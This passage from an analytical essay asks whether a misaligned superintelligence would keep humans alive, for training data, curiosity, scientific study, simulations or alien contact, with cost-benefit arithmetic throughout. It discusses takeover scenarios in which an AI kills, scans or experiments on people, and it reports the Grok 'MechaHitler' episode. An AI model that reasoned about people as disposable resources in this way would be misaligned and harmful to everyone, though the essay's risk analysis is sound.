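Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already hold copies of the web from when people still wrote most of it. If everyone died, there would be no new ratings, demonstrations or reactions, but everything people had already supplied would remain in the archive.

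### What laboratories pay for experts

Mercor, an American start-up, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to the Ukrainian report *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (Minfin, 2026). By August it was paying 30,000 people a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026). That is about $133 each, so most probably work only an hour or two a day.

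Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to the Chinese article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

Experts who train AI earn far more than ordinary trainers. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, while the average AI trainer earns about $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply. He has an interest in making demand sound high, but the laboratories would hardly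 pay these sums for work they could easily do without.

The laboratories' spending is good evidence that human experts still improve today's models. It is weaker evidence that a misaligned superintelligence would need them, partly because the laboratories have human customers. Laboratories value a lawyer's rating because it shows what lawyers want from a product, which an AI with no clients wouldn't need to know.

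AI can also reuse what experts teach it. Foody has written that people will teach AI agents to do a job once so that the agents can do it a million times. Once a lawyer has explained a rule of evidence, the explanation is in the archive and the lawyer isn't needed to repeat it, unlike the cook in the earlier example, who is worth keeping only for future meals.

### When models learn from models

If developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, and repeat this over several generations, the models can get steadily worse. Researchers call this "model collapse" and the machine-made text "synthetic data". The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

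The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The resulting model read the collection in blocks of 64 tokens and predicted the next 64 after each block, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on this artificial collection, then repeated the process.

Shumailov and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real text cut average perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, performance fell, in the paper's words, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church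 towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Part of the reason is that rare things drop out of a finite sample. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 should mention church towers, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions a church tower is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on an earlier model's sentences cannot recover a subject that those sentences leave out. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified language model that model collapse is unavoidable when training uses only synthetic data. It also estimates how much synthetic data developers can safely mix with real data.

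In practice, developers keep the old text when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared keeping the original data with replacing it. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a set of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size for training the next model. The error on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

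They also worked out why, using a much simpler statistical model. Let *e* be the error of the first generation. After *n* generations, the error is

replacing: *e* × *n*

adding: *e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

When developers replace the data, every generation adds the same amount of new error. If they add to it instead, errors from the tenth round affect only a tenth of the training set, and they count for a hundredth as much because the formula squares errors. The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are.

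GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. Keeping this fixed set of stories prevented collapse even though no human had written them.

Xie and Hu (2026), however, warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a mathematical result that collapse persists even when developers mix in real data. Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse, of which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while another said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

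Some of the damage is real by any definition. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and AI-generated data is worse than one trained only on real data. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare material to disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their test with pictures of faces, later generations of the model stopped producing details such as glasses, even though the original photographs were still in the training set.

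This gives an AI a strong reason to look after the archive, but only a weak one to look after the people who wrote it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes findings that a regular supply of new real data prevents collapse too. But "real" in this research means that the data didn't come from the model, so a telescope or a chemistry experiment can supply it. An AI would need new human writing mainly to keep up with changes in how people write. If everyone died, those changes would stop and the archive would stay up to date.

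### Learning without new human data

Games gave the first clear demonstration that an AI could learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Self-play works in games because the rules determine who has won, so no human has to judge the moves.

Computer programs offer a similar advantage, because running a program shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model set its own programming puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. The model is given part of this and has to work out the rest, for example which input would make a given program print 12. Ordinary software then checks the answer by running the program.

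The method also rewards the model for setting useful puzzles. If *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the puzzle is

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle scores 0.75 if the model solves it one time in four. Puzzles that the model always or never solves score zero because it has little to learn from them.

Two models trained this way improved their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although all the puzzles were about programming. On combined tests of mathematics and coding, the method beat earlier ones that had used tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. But the models had already learned from a great deal of human text before they set their first puzzle. Zhao and colleagues therefore show that an AI can sometimes replace new human-made data with its own, but they don't show that it could have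 started without the existing text.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried to do without existing human-made data as well. They began with two untrained models. One writes short, random-looking programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward when its programs help the second keep improving. Neither trains on anything made by people, yet with more computing the second model gets steadily better at predicting English text, images, melodies and DNA.

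Cowsik and colleagues think a model that learns from such programs picks up general patterns like repetition and nesting, which turn up in almost any kind of data. It doesn't pick up what they call contingent information, meaning the particular facts of one data set. It could learn that sentences have parts inside other parts, but not that Paris is in France. The work is an early proof of concept, and the researchers did use some real text and DNA to choose their settings.

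Self-play with language models often stalls. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this to new questions that are worded differently from old ones but require the same reasoning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes another explanation, that the model writing the problems learns to earn its reward without writing useful ones.

The quality of the checker matters too. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering synthetic data through a checker helps at first, but in the long run the model converges on the knowledge built into the checker. This is fine when the checker is a computer running a program, but it's a bigger problem for a legal brief or a joke, where the checker may be another language model that inaccurately rates how persuasive or funny the writing is.

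The evidence is thinner for tasks without a clear right answer. *G-Zero* (2026) tries to extend self-play to open-ended writing without human ratings, but cautions that unfiltered training on a model's own output still risks collapse. Mercor seems to be preparing for a change. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, which builds simulated software environments where AI can practice tasks. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some cases.

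A misaligned AI might find this easier than the laboratories do. The laboratories need models that satisfy people, which is hard to check automatically, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can measure success by counting them.

### The case for humanity as irreplaceable data

One argument for human survival starts from the idea that learning is a form of compression. An AI that understands planetary motion can store a few equations instead of a huge table of positions. To become more capable, it needs new patterns to compress, and it can't get them from its own simulations, which only work out the consequences of what it already knows. Stars and empty space are fairly simple, so human civilization may be the richest source of new patterns within reach.

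The next step in the argument is that the AI might one day meet a rival. For example, an AI that makes paperclips could spread through space and run into one that makes screwdrivers. The first AI can't know in advance which idea would decide that contest, so it would be foolish to destroy people, a source of ideas it couldn't rebuild. It should also interfere with them as little as possible, since its influence would contaminate the data.

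A similar essay, *AI Needs Us?*, adds that people may be too complicated to simulate. The only way to find out what some systems will do is to let them run. If human society is one of these systems, no stored model can fully replace it.

This may well be true, but being hard to predict doesn't make something worth learning from. A long series of coin tosses has no shorter description than the series itself, and nobody learns anything by studying it. Cowsik and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered rewarding their first model for programs whose output was hard to predict. The model could have earned the reward just by adding random noise. One reader of *AI Needs Us?* made the related objection that an AI could also learn endless new digits of pi, and could use the atoms in people to build computers to calculate them.

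The claim about simulations is also too strong, because working out the consequences of what is already known can take most of the effort. AlphaZero started with the complete rules of chess, and in a sense every good move follows from them, but it still had to play a great many games to find those moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply differently in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They argue that a superintelligence wanting varied advice could design AI minds that would be more diverse than people and use less energy. They also point out that in chess, a human and an AI playing together now do worse than the AI alone.

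The argument's best defense is that keeping people would take so little energy. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light. If the AI faced a rival that could take everything it had, giving up all of Earth's sunlight would be worthwhile as long as this raised the AI's chance of winning by more than one in two billion. Human civilization might conceivably make that much difference. But the AI would have to believe that people would help more than any other use of the same energy, such as running those other minds or designing better weapons.

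### Skills and facts about people

A superintelligence might still learn skills from people, since weaker players sometimes find moves that stronger players have overlooked. But a demonstration by someone worse at the task is usually a poor example, and a rater can't help if she can't tell which of two answers is better.

Zhao and colleagues expect that human-made tasks may have little to teach a superintelligent system. In mathematics, it is already beginning to get harder to write problems that AI models can't solve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, helps train models for Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer half an hour later.

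A superintelligence would stop needing human-made data for a particular skill once it could set itself harder problems than people can and check the answers more reliably. Present evidence suggests this would happen first in programming and mathematics. It could take longer for taste and humor, if the AI wanted them at all.

An AI can't learn facts about people just by becoming more intelligent. No amount of self-play would show it what a particular town thinks of its mayor, or how parents in Lagos would respond to a new vaccine. It needs existing records or living people to learn these things.

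However, most such facts are useful only for dealing with people. An AI that relied on human miners would want to know what might make them strike, but it would no longer need to know this once the miners were gone. The data is therefore usually valuable only if people are there for some other reason. The exceptions are an AI that studies humans scientifically and one whose goal is to get a human response, such as approval.

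### How much listening would be enough

Living people produce far more data than the archive holds. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT produces 100 billion words a day, which they take to be a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. People would then produce about 100 trillion words a day, most of them presumably spoken and never recorded. In ten days, they would produce about as many words as there are tokens in all available text.

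An AI with enough microphones could record everything people say, but each extra word would teach it less than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that its error in predicting people is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. Each tenfold increase in data would then cut the remaining error by about a fifth.

| Data, compared with today's archive | Time needed to record it | Error remaining |
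|---|---|---|
| 1 time | none | 100% |
| 10 times | 3 months | 79% |
| 100 times | 2.7 years | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 27 years | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 270 years | 40% |

The exponent is a guess, and society would change over 270 years, giving the AI new things to learn. But the pattern would be similar with other small exponents. The AI would learn more in the first three months than in the next two years, while the upkeep of people would stay the same or rise. At some point another year of listening would be worth less than the land and energy that people use.

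The AI might not need to listen to everyone, either. A random poll of 1,000 people usually comes within about 3 percentage points of the result for a whole country, so a few thousand people might be enough to show how humans typically behave. Rare traits are harder to sample. If the AI kept 10,000 people at random, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them had a trait found in one person in 10,000, by the same calculation as for the church towers. An AI that cared about rare cases would want to keep more people, or to record everyone thoroughly before reducing their number.

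An AI that wanted uncontaminated data would have a reason to leave the people who produce it alone, because captives don't behave like free citizens. But this holds only if the AI wants to learn about ordinary life. If it wanted new ideas, it might get more of them from forced labor, or from a species it had engineered to be inventive, than from a happy and undisturbed society.

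## Humans as objects of scientific study

Most facts about people are useful only for dealing with people, but a curious AI might want them anyway. In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just started the company xAI, proposed making AI safe on this basis, by building one that was as curious and truthful as possible. He said in an audio discussion on Twitter that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

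He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip and do the opposite.

### What Musk has said since

In 2023, Dezeen reported that xAI's website gave the company's goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe". Musk has continued to claim that this goal would protect people. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that anyone trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity was heading, so an AI that kept to its mission would rather watch people prosper than eliminate them. He also predicted in an interview with The Economist, according to Cockatoo's transcript, that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity".

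Musk has become more open about the plan's limits. He told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that these were only probabilities, and that humans wouldn't be in control of something vastly more intelligent. According to the Chinese transcript in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he repeated to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that a curious AI would want to see what became of humanity. But he also said that an AI thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

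A superintelligence might leave humans alive because it finds them interesting or because it ignores them. If it finds them interesting, it has something to lose by killing them, whereas an AI that ignores them will leave them alone only until it wants their land.

In December 2026, Elon Musk told Tablet Magazine that he wanted to "imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of thought and expression, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his question in 2023 about whose morality a programmer should choose. Giving AI these values would also make curiosity less important to the plan, because an AI that valued people's freedom would have a reason to spare them even if it didn't find them interesting.

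### Wanting to know and needing to know

The online essay *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* distinguishes curiosity, which values truth for its own sake, from the more common interest in truths that help with something else. Its example of curiosity is a child who loves dinosaurs without expecting the facts to be useful. An AI that is curious in this sense has knowledge as a terminal goal, while any other AI would seek information only as a means, as a driver looks at a map.

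Musk's plan depends on the AI being like the child. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would be. They point out that human chess players need dedication and a drive to win, but chess programs win without feeling either. A superintelligence could likewise form and test hypotheses without being fascinated by anything. Their argument doesn't rule out building a curious AI, and researchers have already made simple ones by rewarding a program for reaching situations that it predicts badly. But random noise can distract such a program, the problem that Cowsik and colleagues ran into.

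Scott Alexander raised a broader difficulty within days of Musk's talk, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). If xAI rewards an AI for behaving curiously, the AI may explore the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, but many different goals would produce that behavior. If its real goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it might do best by emptying the solar system, because it would then know everything there. If it is curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters.

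In his essay on curiosity, Alexander notes that human curiosity is selective, since people care far more about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom. To give an AI the same tastes, its designers would have to work out which truths people find interesting, find a way to train for them, and make sure the AI had really adopted them. Alexander argues that this is no easier than giving an AI human values directly. Without such tastes, the AI might be interested in some peculiar part of people. He imagines that the least predictable thing about humans is how fingerprints form, and that the AI grows a trillion fingers in vats.

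xAI's own product shows how crude the available methods are. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. An instruction to a chatbot is a much weaker tool than training, so the episode says little about what a superintelligence would want. It does show that asking for truthfulness is not enough to get it.

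### More interesting than robots

Patel asked Musk whether humans were the most interesting thing an AI could make from their atoms. Musk answered that killing everyone would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity might develop.

In terms of the inequality *B* > *U* + *R*, he was arguing that upkeep (*U*) is tiny for an AI with the resources of many stars, and that people supply something no robot can. But he compared people with the dullest alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that liked interesting things could use the same matter and energy to make minds that interested it more. Alexander suggests that after studying people for a thousand years, an AI might start to find intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

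Musk also told Patel that he wanted many types of consciousness, not just a large quantity of it. An AI that collected types would have a reason to keep humans even if it found other minds more interesting. But it would need only a few specimens of each type, so it would have a reason to keep only a few people.

### What happens to the subjects

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies seldom benefit. He imagines an AI that makes half of humanity happy and the other half miserable so that it can compare them, or one that keeps people in tanks and pokes them to see what happens. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, but once they knew the result, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

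The essay on curiosity adds that an AI might preserve poverty and disease to see how people cope, or stop only some people from aging to see what an immortal elite would do. Judging by fiction, people are more curious about conflict than harmony, so an AI with perfectly human curiosity might be no kinder.

When Patel objected that people trying to understand the universe haven't helped chimpanzees to spread, Musk replied more hopefully that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set aside protected areas for them. That is true, but curiosity is only part of why people protect chimpanzees. American laboratories experimented on them for decades. In 2011 an expert committee concluded that other methods had made most of this biomedical research unnecessary, and in 2015 the National Institutes of Health stopped supporting it. By then there was little scientific reason to keep the animals,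 and they went to sanctuaries because people cared what happened to them.

A study of ordinary life would require people to live normally, but this would protect them only from treatment that would spoil that study. For example, studying how towns respond to famine would require letting a town go hungry.

### The value of one more experiment

For an AI that wants knowledge as a means, the value of information is how much better it expects to do by deciding after it learns something instead of before. Suppose it is considering a new chip based on a trick that human brains seem to use to save energy. The chip is worth 100 if the trick works in silicon, but the AI loses 40 if it doesn't. Keeping the old chip gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the trick works, building the chip now is worth

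100*p* − 40(1 − *p*)

on average. If a study of living brains could settle the question first, the AI would build the chip only when the trick worked, which is worth 100*p*. When *p* is high, the AI would have built the chip anyway, so the study saves it 40(1 − *p*). When *p* is low, it would have kept the old chip, so the study gains it 100*p*. The value of the study is whichever of these is smaller.

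An AI that simply wanted to know the answer would value the study differently. One way to measure what it has left to learn is in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The amount is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Chance that the trick works (*p*) | Value of the study for choosing a chip | Left to learn (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 20 | 1.00 |
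| 90% | 4 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The curious AI is equally interested at 10 percent and at 90 percent. The chip designer would value the study more at 10 percent, because without it the designer could miss a gain of 100. If the designer had no way to make the chip, the study would be worth nothing to it, though the curious AI would still want the answer. Both lose interest as they approach certainty. An AI that already understood human brains well would mostly face questions like the one in the bottom row.

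People could stay interesting for longer if they kept raising new questions. Musk's argument relies on this, since nobody can look up what humanity will do in 500 years. In one online debate about whether AIs would study human history, a participant thought a single generation would supply more than enough data, and another guessed that the subject would last for billions of years because of what it might reveal about aliens. A third replied that even an inexhaustible subject wouldn't be enough, because studying people would also have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of. That reply seems right for an AI with limited resources and a wide range of interests, since other projects, such as building a larger telescope, would also produce new information.

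### How many people a study needs

Statisticians can estimate how common a trait is from a small random sample. If a fraction *p* of people have the trait and *n* people are in the sample, the usual margin of error, which 95 percent of samples stay within, is about

2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When half of people have the trait, this comes to 1/√*n*.

| People studied | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
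| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 0.001% |

Going from 10,000 people to 8 billion multiplies upkeep by 800,000 and makes the answer only about 900 times more precise. (A study of all 8 billion would have no sampling error about the people now alive. The last row is the error in using them to learn about humans in general, including those not yet born.)

It is possible to work out how many people an AI would keep if it wanted only this sort of precision. Suppose its loss from ignorance is proportional to the margin of error, *a*/√*n*, and each person's upkeep is *c*. The total, *a*/√*n* + *cn*, is smallest when

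*n* = (*a*/2*c*)^(2/3)

If precision became 1,000 times more valuable relative to upkeep, the best sample would be only 100 times larger. Increasing the best sample from 10,000 people to 8 billion would require precision to become about 700 million times more valuable. So even a large fall in upkeep wouldn't save most people if scientific study were the AI's only reason for keeping them.

#### Societies and rare people

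A random sample of 10,000 people would probably include at most one person from Iceland. Hardly any of its members would know each other, and they would have no common language, market or government. An AI could learn a lot from them about memory or digestion, but very little about how a city works.

A superintelligence that wanted to study human societies would have to maintain them. People speak about 7,000 languages, and keeping 500 speakers of each, a guess at the size of a working community, would take 3.5 million people. In an experiment to find what fraction of towns would rebel under a certain law, each town would count as one observation, however many people lived there. With 100 towns of 10,000 people each, the study would need a million people and have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 1 point would take 10,000 towns and 100 million people.

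Studying how humans govern themselves is probably the best scientific reason for a superintelligence to keep a large human population. It would still justify keeping only about one person in 80, and only if the AI cared a great deal about the subject.

The AI would need about 3 million people chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million trait. It could instead test everyone alive and keep the people with unusual genes or talents. The scientific risk is that it would discard people with a trait it hadn't yet thought to look for.

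An AI would have more reason to let people reproduce if it used them for research than if it used them for labor, because studying growth or inheritance would require new generations. It might also decide who had children with whom, as people do with laboratory mice.

### Scans and simulations

An AI could also preserve useful information about people without keeping them alive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises the possibility that an AI would take human brains apart, scan them and store any information relevant to its goals in a more efficient form. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI scans its victims' brains for much the same reason.

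Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals and use the scans to run simulations. Most of the simulations would be crude, since a study of traffic, for example, doesn't need simulated drivers with childhood memories. He expects the AI to lose interest once it has learned the general principles of intelligent life, and then to dismantle the Earth to build a particle accelerator.

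A scan captures a brain at one moment, and the AI would also have to know how the parts interact to predict what the person would do next. Today's scientists are a long way from either step. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. An early superintelligence might therefore need living subjects for some time, at least to learn how to simulate them.

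Energy use might also delay the switch to simulations. Restrepo's highest estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Present AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations a second per watt, so the simulation would use about a megawatt, while a living brain uses about 20 watts. But a living person also needs food, and growing it takes land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and solar panels on that much land would supply roughly 80 kilowatts on average. If chips became about 12 times more efficient, those panels could power the simulation. If a brain needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also plausible, they could power about 80 simulations with present chips.

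Simulations would also allow better experiments. Nobody can raise the same child twice, once in a rich family and once in a poor one, so scientists compare large groups and hope that other differences cancel out. An AI with an accurate simulation could copy a simulated child and change only the family. It would need fewer subjects and could simulate their lives faster than real time.

Living people would remain useful for checking the simulations. The AI would need about 10,000 real voters to find out whether simulated voters behaved like them to within a percentage point. Real people would be most useful for testing situations unlike any in the AI's records, where it had the least reason to trust the simulations. The AI would need people less as the simulations passed more of these tests, and would stop needing them for this purpose once the remaining errors no longer mattered to it. An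 AI interested only in broad principles might reach that point early.

Alexander doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and he points out that the AI wouldn't care. If they are conscious, replacing living subjects with simulations could greatly increase the number of minds that suffer in experiments, since the AI could copy the simulations at will.

### The AI's own origins

Studying humans could also help an AI understand itself, because people built it. Even an AI with no other interest in humans might want to know why it has its goals, whether its makers left a flaw or hidden restriction in it, and what other AIs built by the same people would be like.

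The best evidence about an AI's past would usually be in computer files. Developers keep logs of a model's training, along with the data, the code and saved copies of the model from different stages. An AI with these materials could retrain the model without one batch of data and see what changed. This would show the effect of that batch more reliably than any interview could.

The developers would know some things that aren't in the logs. They might remember why they rejected an earlier version, or which experiment they abandoned because a deadline was close. If 10,000 people had worked on an AI and its predecessors, the AI could interview them all at the same time, ten hours a day, and finish 100 hours with each person in ten days. Their memories would only get worse after that, so the interviews give the AI a reason to keep just these 10,000 people alive, and for less than a month.

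An AI might also value its history for sentimental reasons, or for some AI equivalent of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely, and that it wouldn't require living people anyway. The AI might preserve their brains in something like amber, or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. They consider being valued as a relic a horrible outcome too. An AI that kept living people as relics would want them to stay as they are, even if they wanted to leave.

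A harder question about origins is whether people were bound to build an AI like this one. History provides only one case. Apes, fossils and DNA could help explain how human intelligence evolved, but they couldn't show what would have happened if different people had invented the computer. To test this, an AI would need many separate societies that had not yet built AI, and would have to watch each one for decades without revealing itself. People alive now would be poor subjects because they already know that AI is possible.

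## Keeping humans in case of contact with alien civilizations

An AI that spread through space might meet another civilization, or an AI built by one. Studying people beforehand could help it predict how other evolved species behave. It could also sell people, or records of them, to aliens who wanted them. Or it could point to living, well-treated people as proof of its restraint. Only this last use clearly requires people to be alive and well, though writers often don't distinguish between the three.

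### When an AI might meet anyone

These reasons for keeping humans depend on there being aliens to meet. The best-known estimate of how common they are comes from the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A grabby civilization expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops civilizations like ours from arising there.

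The model starts from a puzzle, which is that people seem to have appeared very early in the history of the universe. Hanson and colleagues assume that life has to pass through several "hard steps", perhaps including the first complex cells, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time *T* is proportional to

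*T*ⁿ

They estimate *n* from the fact that hard steps completed in time tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of a habitable window of about 5.4 billion, which suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1, or roughly 4 steps. But life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. They use 6 as a middle estimate.

If advanced life requires six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. About 95 percent of stars outlast the sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues suggest that it won't, because grabby civilizations will fill the universe first. If so, any civilization that sees an empty sky must have appeared before then.

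"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" estimates the birth rate of grabby civilizations by assuming that humanity's date is typical for a civilization about to start expanding. It concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because astronomers see no alien territory. If they expanded slowly, their territory would usually appear as a patch of sky much larger than the full moon. Few civilizations would see a fast expander before it reached them, because it would arrive soon after its own light.

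On these assumptions, there is about one grabby civilization per million galaxies, and together they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. If an AI from Earth became grabby too, it would probably meet another in 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues give figures for two scenarios, where the power is *n* adjusted to apply to whole regions of space:

| Scenario | 1% chance of meeting within | 25% chance | 75% chance |
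|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Power of 12, three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

Civilizations that never expand could be closer, but Hanson and colleagues don't expect many. If the power in their model is 6, there would have to be more than 10,000 such civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one to have existed in our galaxy.

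The main criticism is that there may be no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the great transitions in the history of life could not happen until the Earth's surface became suitable for them, and may then have been fairly likely. In that case, people appeared late in the Earth's habitable life because the planet took that long to become suitable for them. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but if they are right, the formula above doesn't apply and the dates in the table lose much of their basis.

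In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) thinks this criticism weakens the grabby aliens argument and offers a simpler model without hard steps. Its only parameters are the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the machines' speed, and the date when launches can begin. At a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now, and close to the speed of light, one per billion would be enough.

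Those numbers show how few launches it would take, but not how many there have been. To estimate that, Kipping has to decide what people can infer from their own existence. One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if one were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Since observers like us can arise only in the gaps, finding ourselves in a gap then reveals almost nothing about how full the rest of the universe is. Another rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If observers appear in proportion to the launch rate λ, the weight is proportional to

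λ*e*^(−*k*λ)

where *k* depends on the machines' speed and how long they have had to spread. This is greatest when *k*λ is 1, which makes the universe about 63 percent full. So an AI could conclude that most of the universe was already taken, or that it had no idea, depending on a question philosophers haven't settled.

Some papers also question how well the grabby model fits with astronomy. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that people would have to live in an unusually empty part of the universe, which is in tension with the cosmological principle, the idea that the universe is much the same everywhere on a large scale. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilizations would be easy to see. Hanson and colleagues accept that if they are hard to see, the fact that we see none is poor evidence about how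 fast they expand. An AI might then also run into one with little warning.

### One species is one observation

In the online debate about whether AIs would study human history, one participant argued that even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would study its origins closely, because aliens might be the greatest threat it ever faced and humans are a major clue to what evolution produces. The participant thought this was true of a broad range of superintelligences, though not necessarily of 99 percent of those likely to be built.

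The replies mostly proposed substitutes for living humans. The AI could study a single generation of humans, run simulations, study animals, or engineer new species and test its theories on them, whereas it can't run experiments on history. And if AIs often replace the species that build them, the AI would learn more about its future neighbors by studying other AIs. The original participant answered that human history would be irreplaceable if early wars destroyed it. The AI could guard against that loss by making several copies of the historical record, which doesn't require keeping people alive.

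There is also a statistical problem. Suppose the AI wants to know how many technological species attack strangers, and at first considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it has observed *n* species and *s* of them were aggressive, the chance that the next one is aggressive is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Before the AI studies any species, it puts the chance that an alien species is aggressive at 1/2. If it decides that humans are aggressive, the chance rises to 2/3. Watching humans for another thousand years wouldn't change that figure, because eight billion people are still only one species. More study might show why humans fight, which would help the AI guess whether the same causes exist elsewhere. But it would soon learn more from a second species than from more humans.

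The AI could work out some of what aliens might be like without leaving Earth. Mills and colleagues mention that image-forming eyes evolved separately perhaps 40 times, so it is a reasonable guess that an alien would have eyes. The AI would compare octopuses, birds and insects to find other traits that evolved repeatedly. It would look mainly at rocks and genomes to find out whether intelligence was a fluke.

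One critic in the debate added that the AI could do this research on brains in vats, or on people living on a film set without knowing it.

### Selling people or their records

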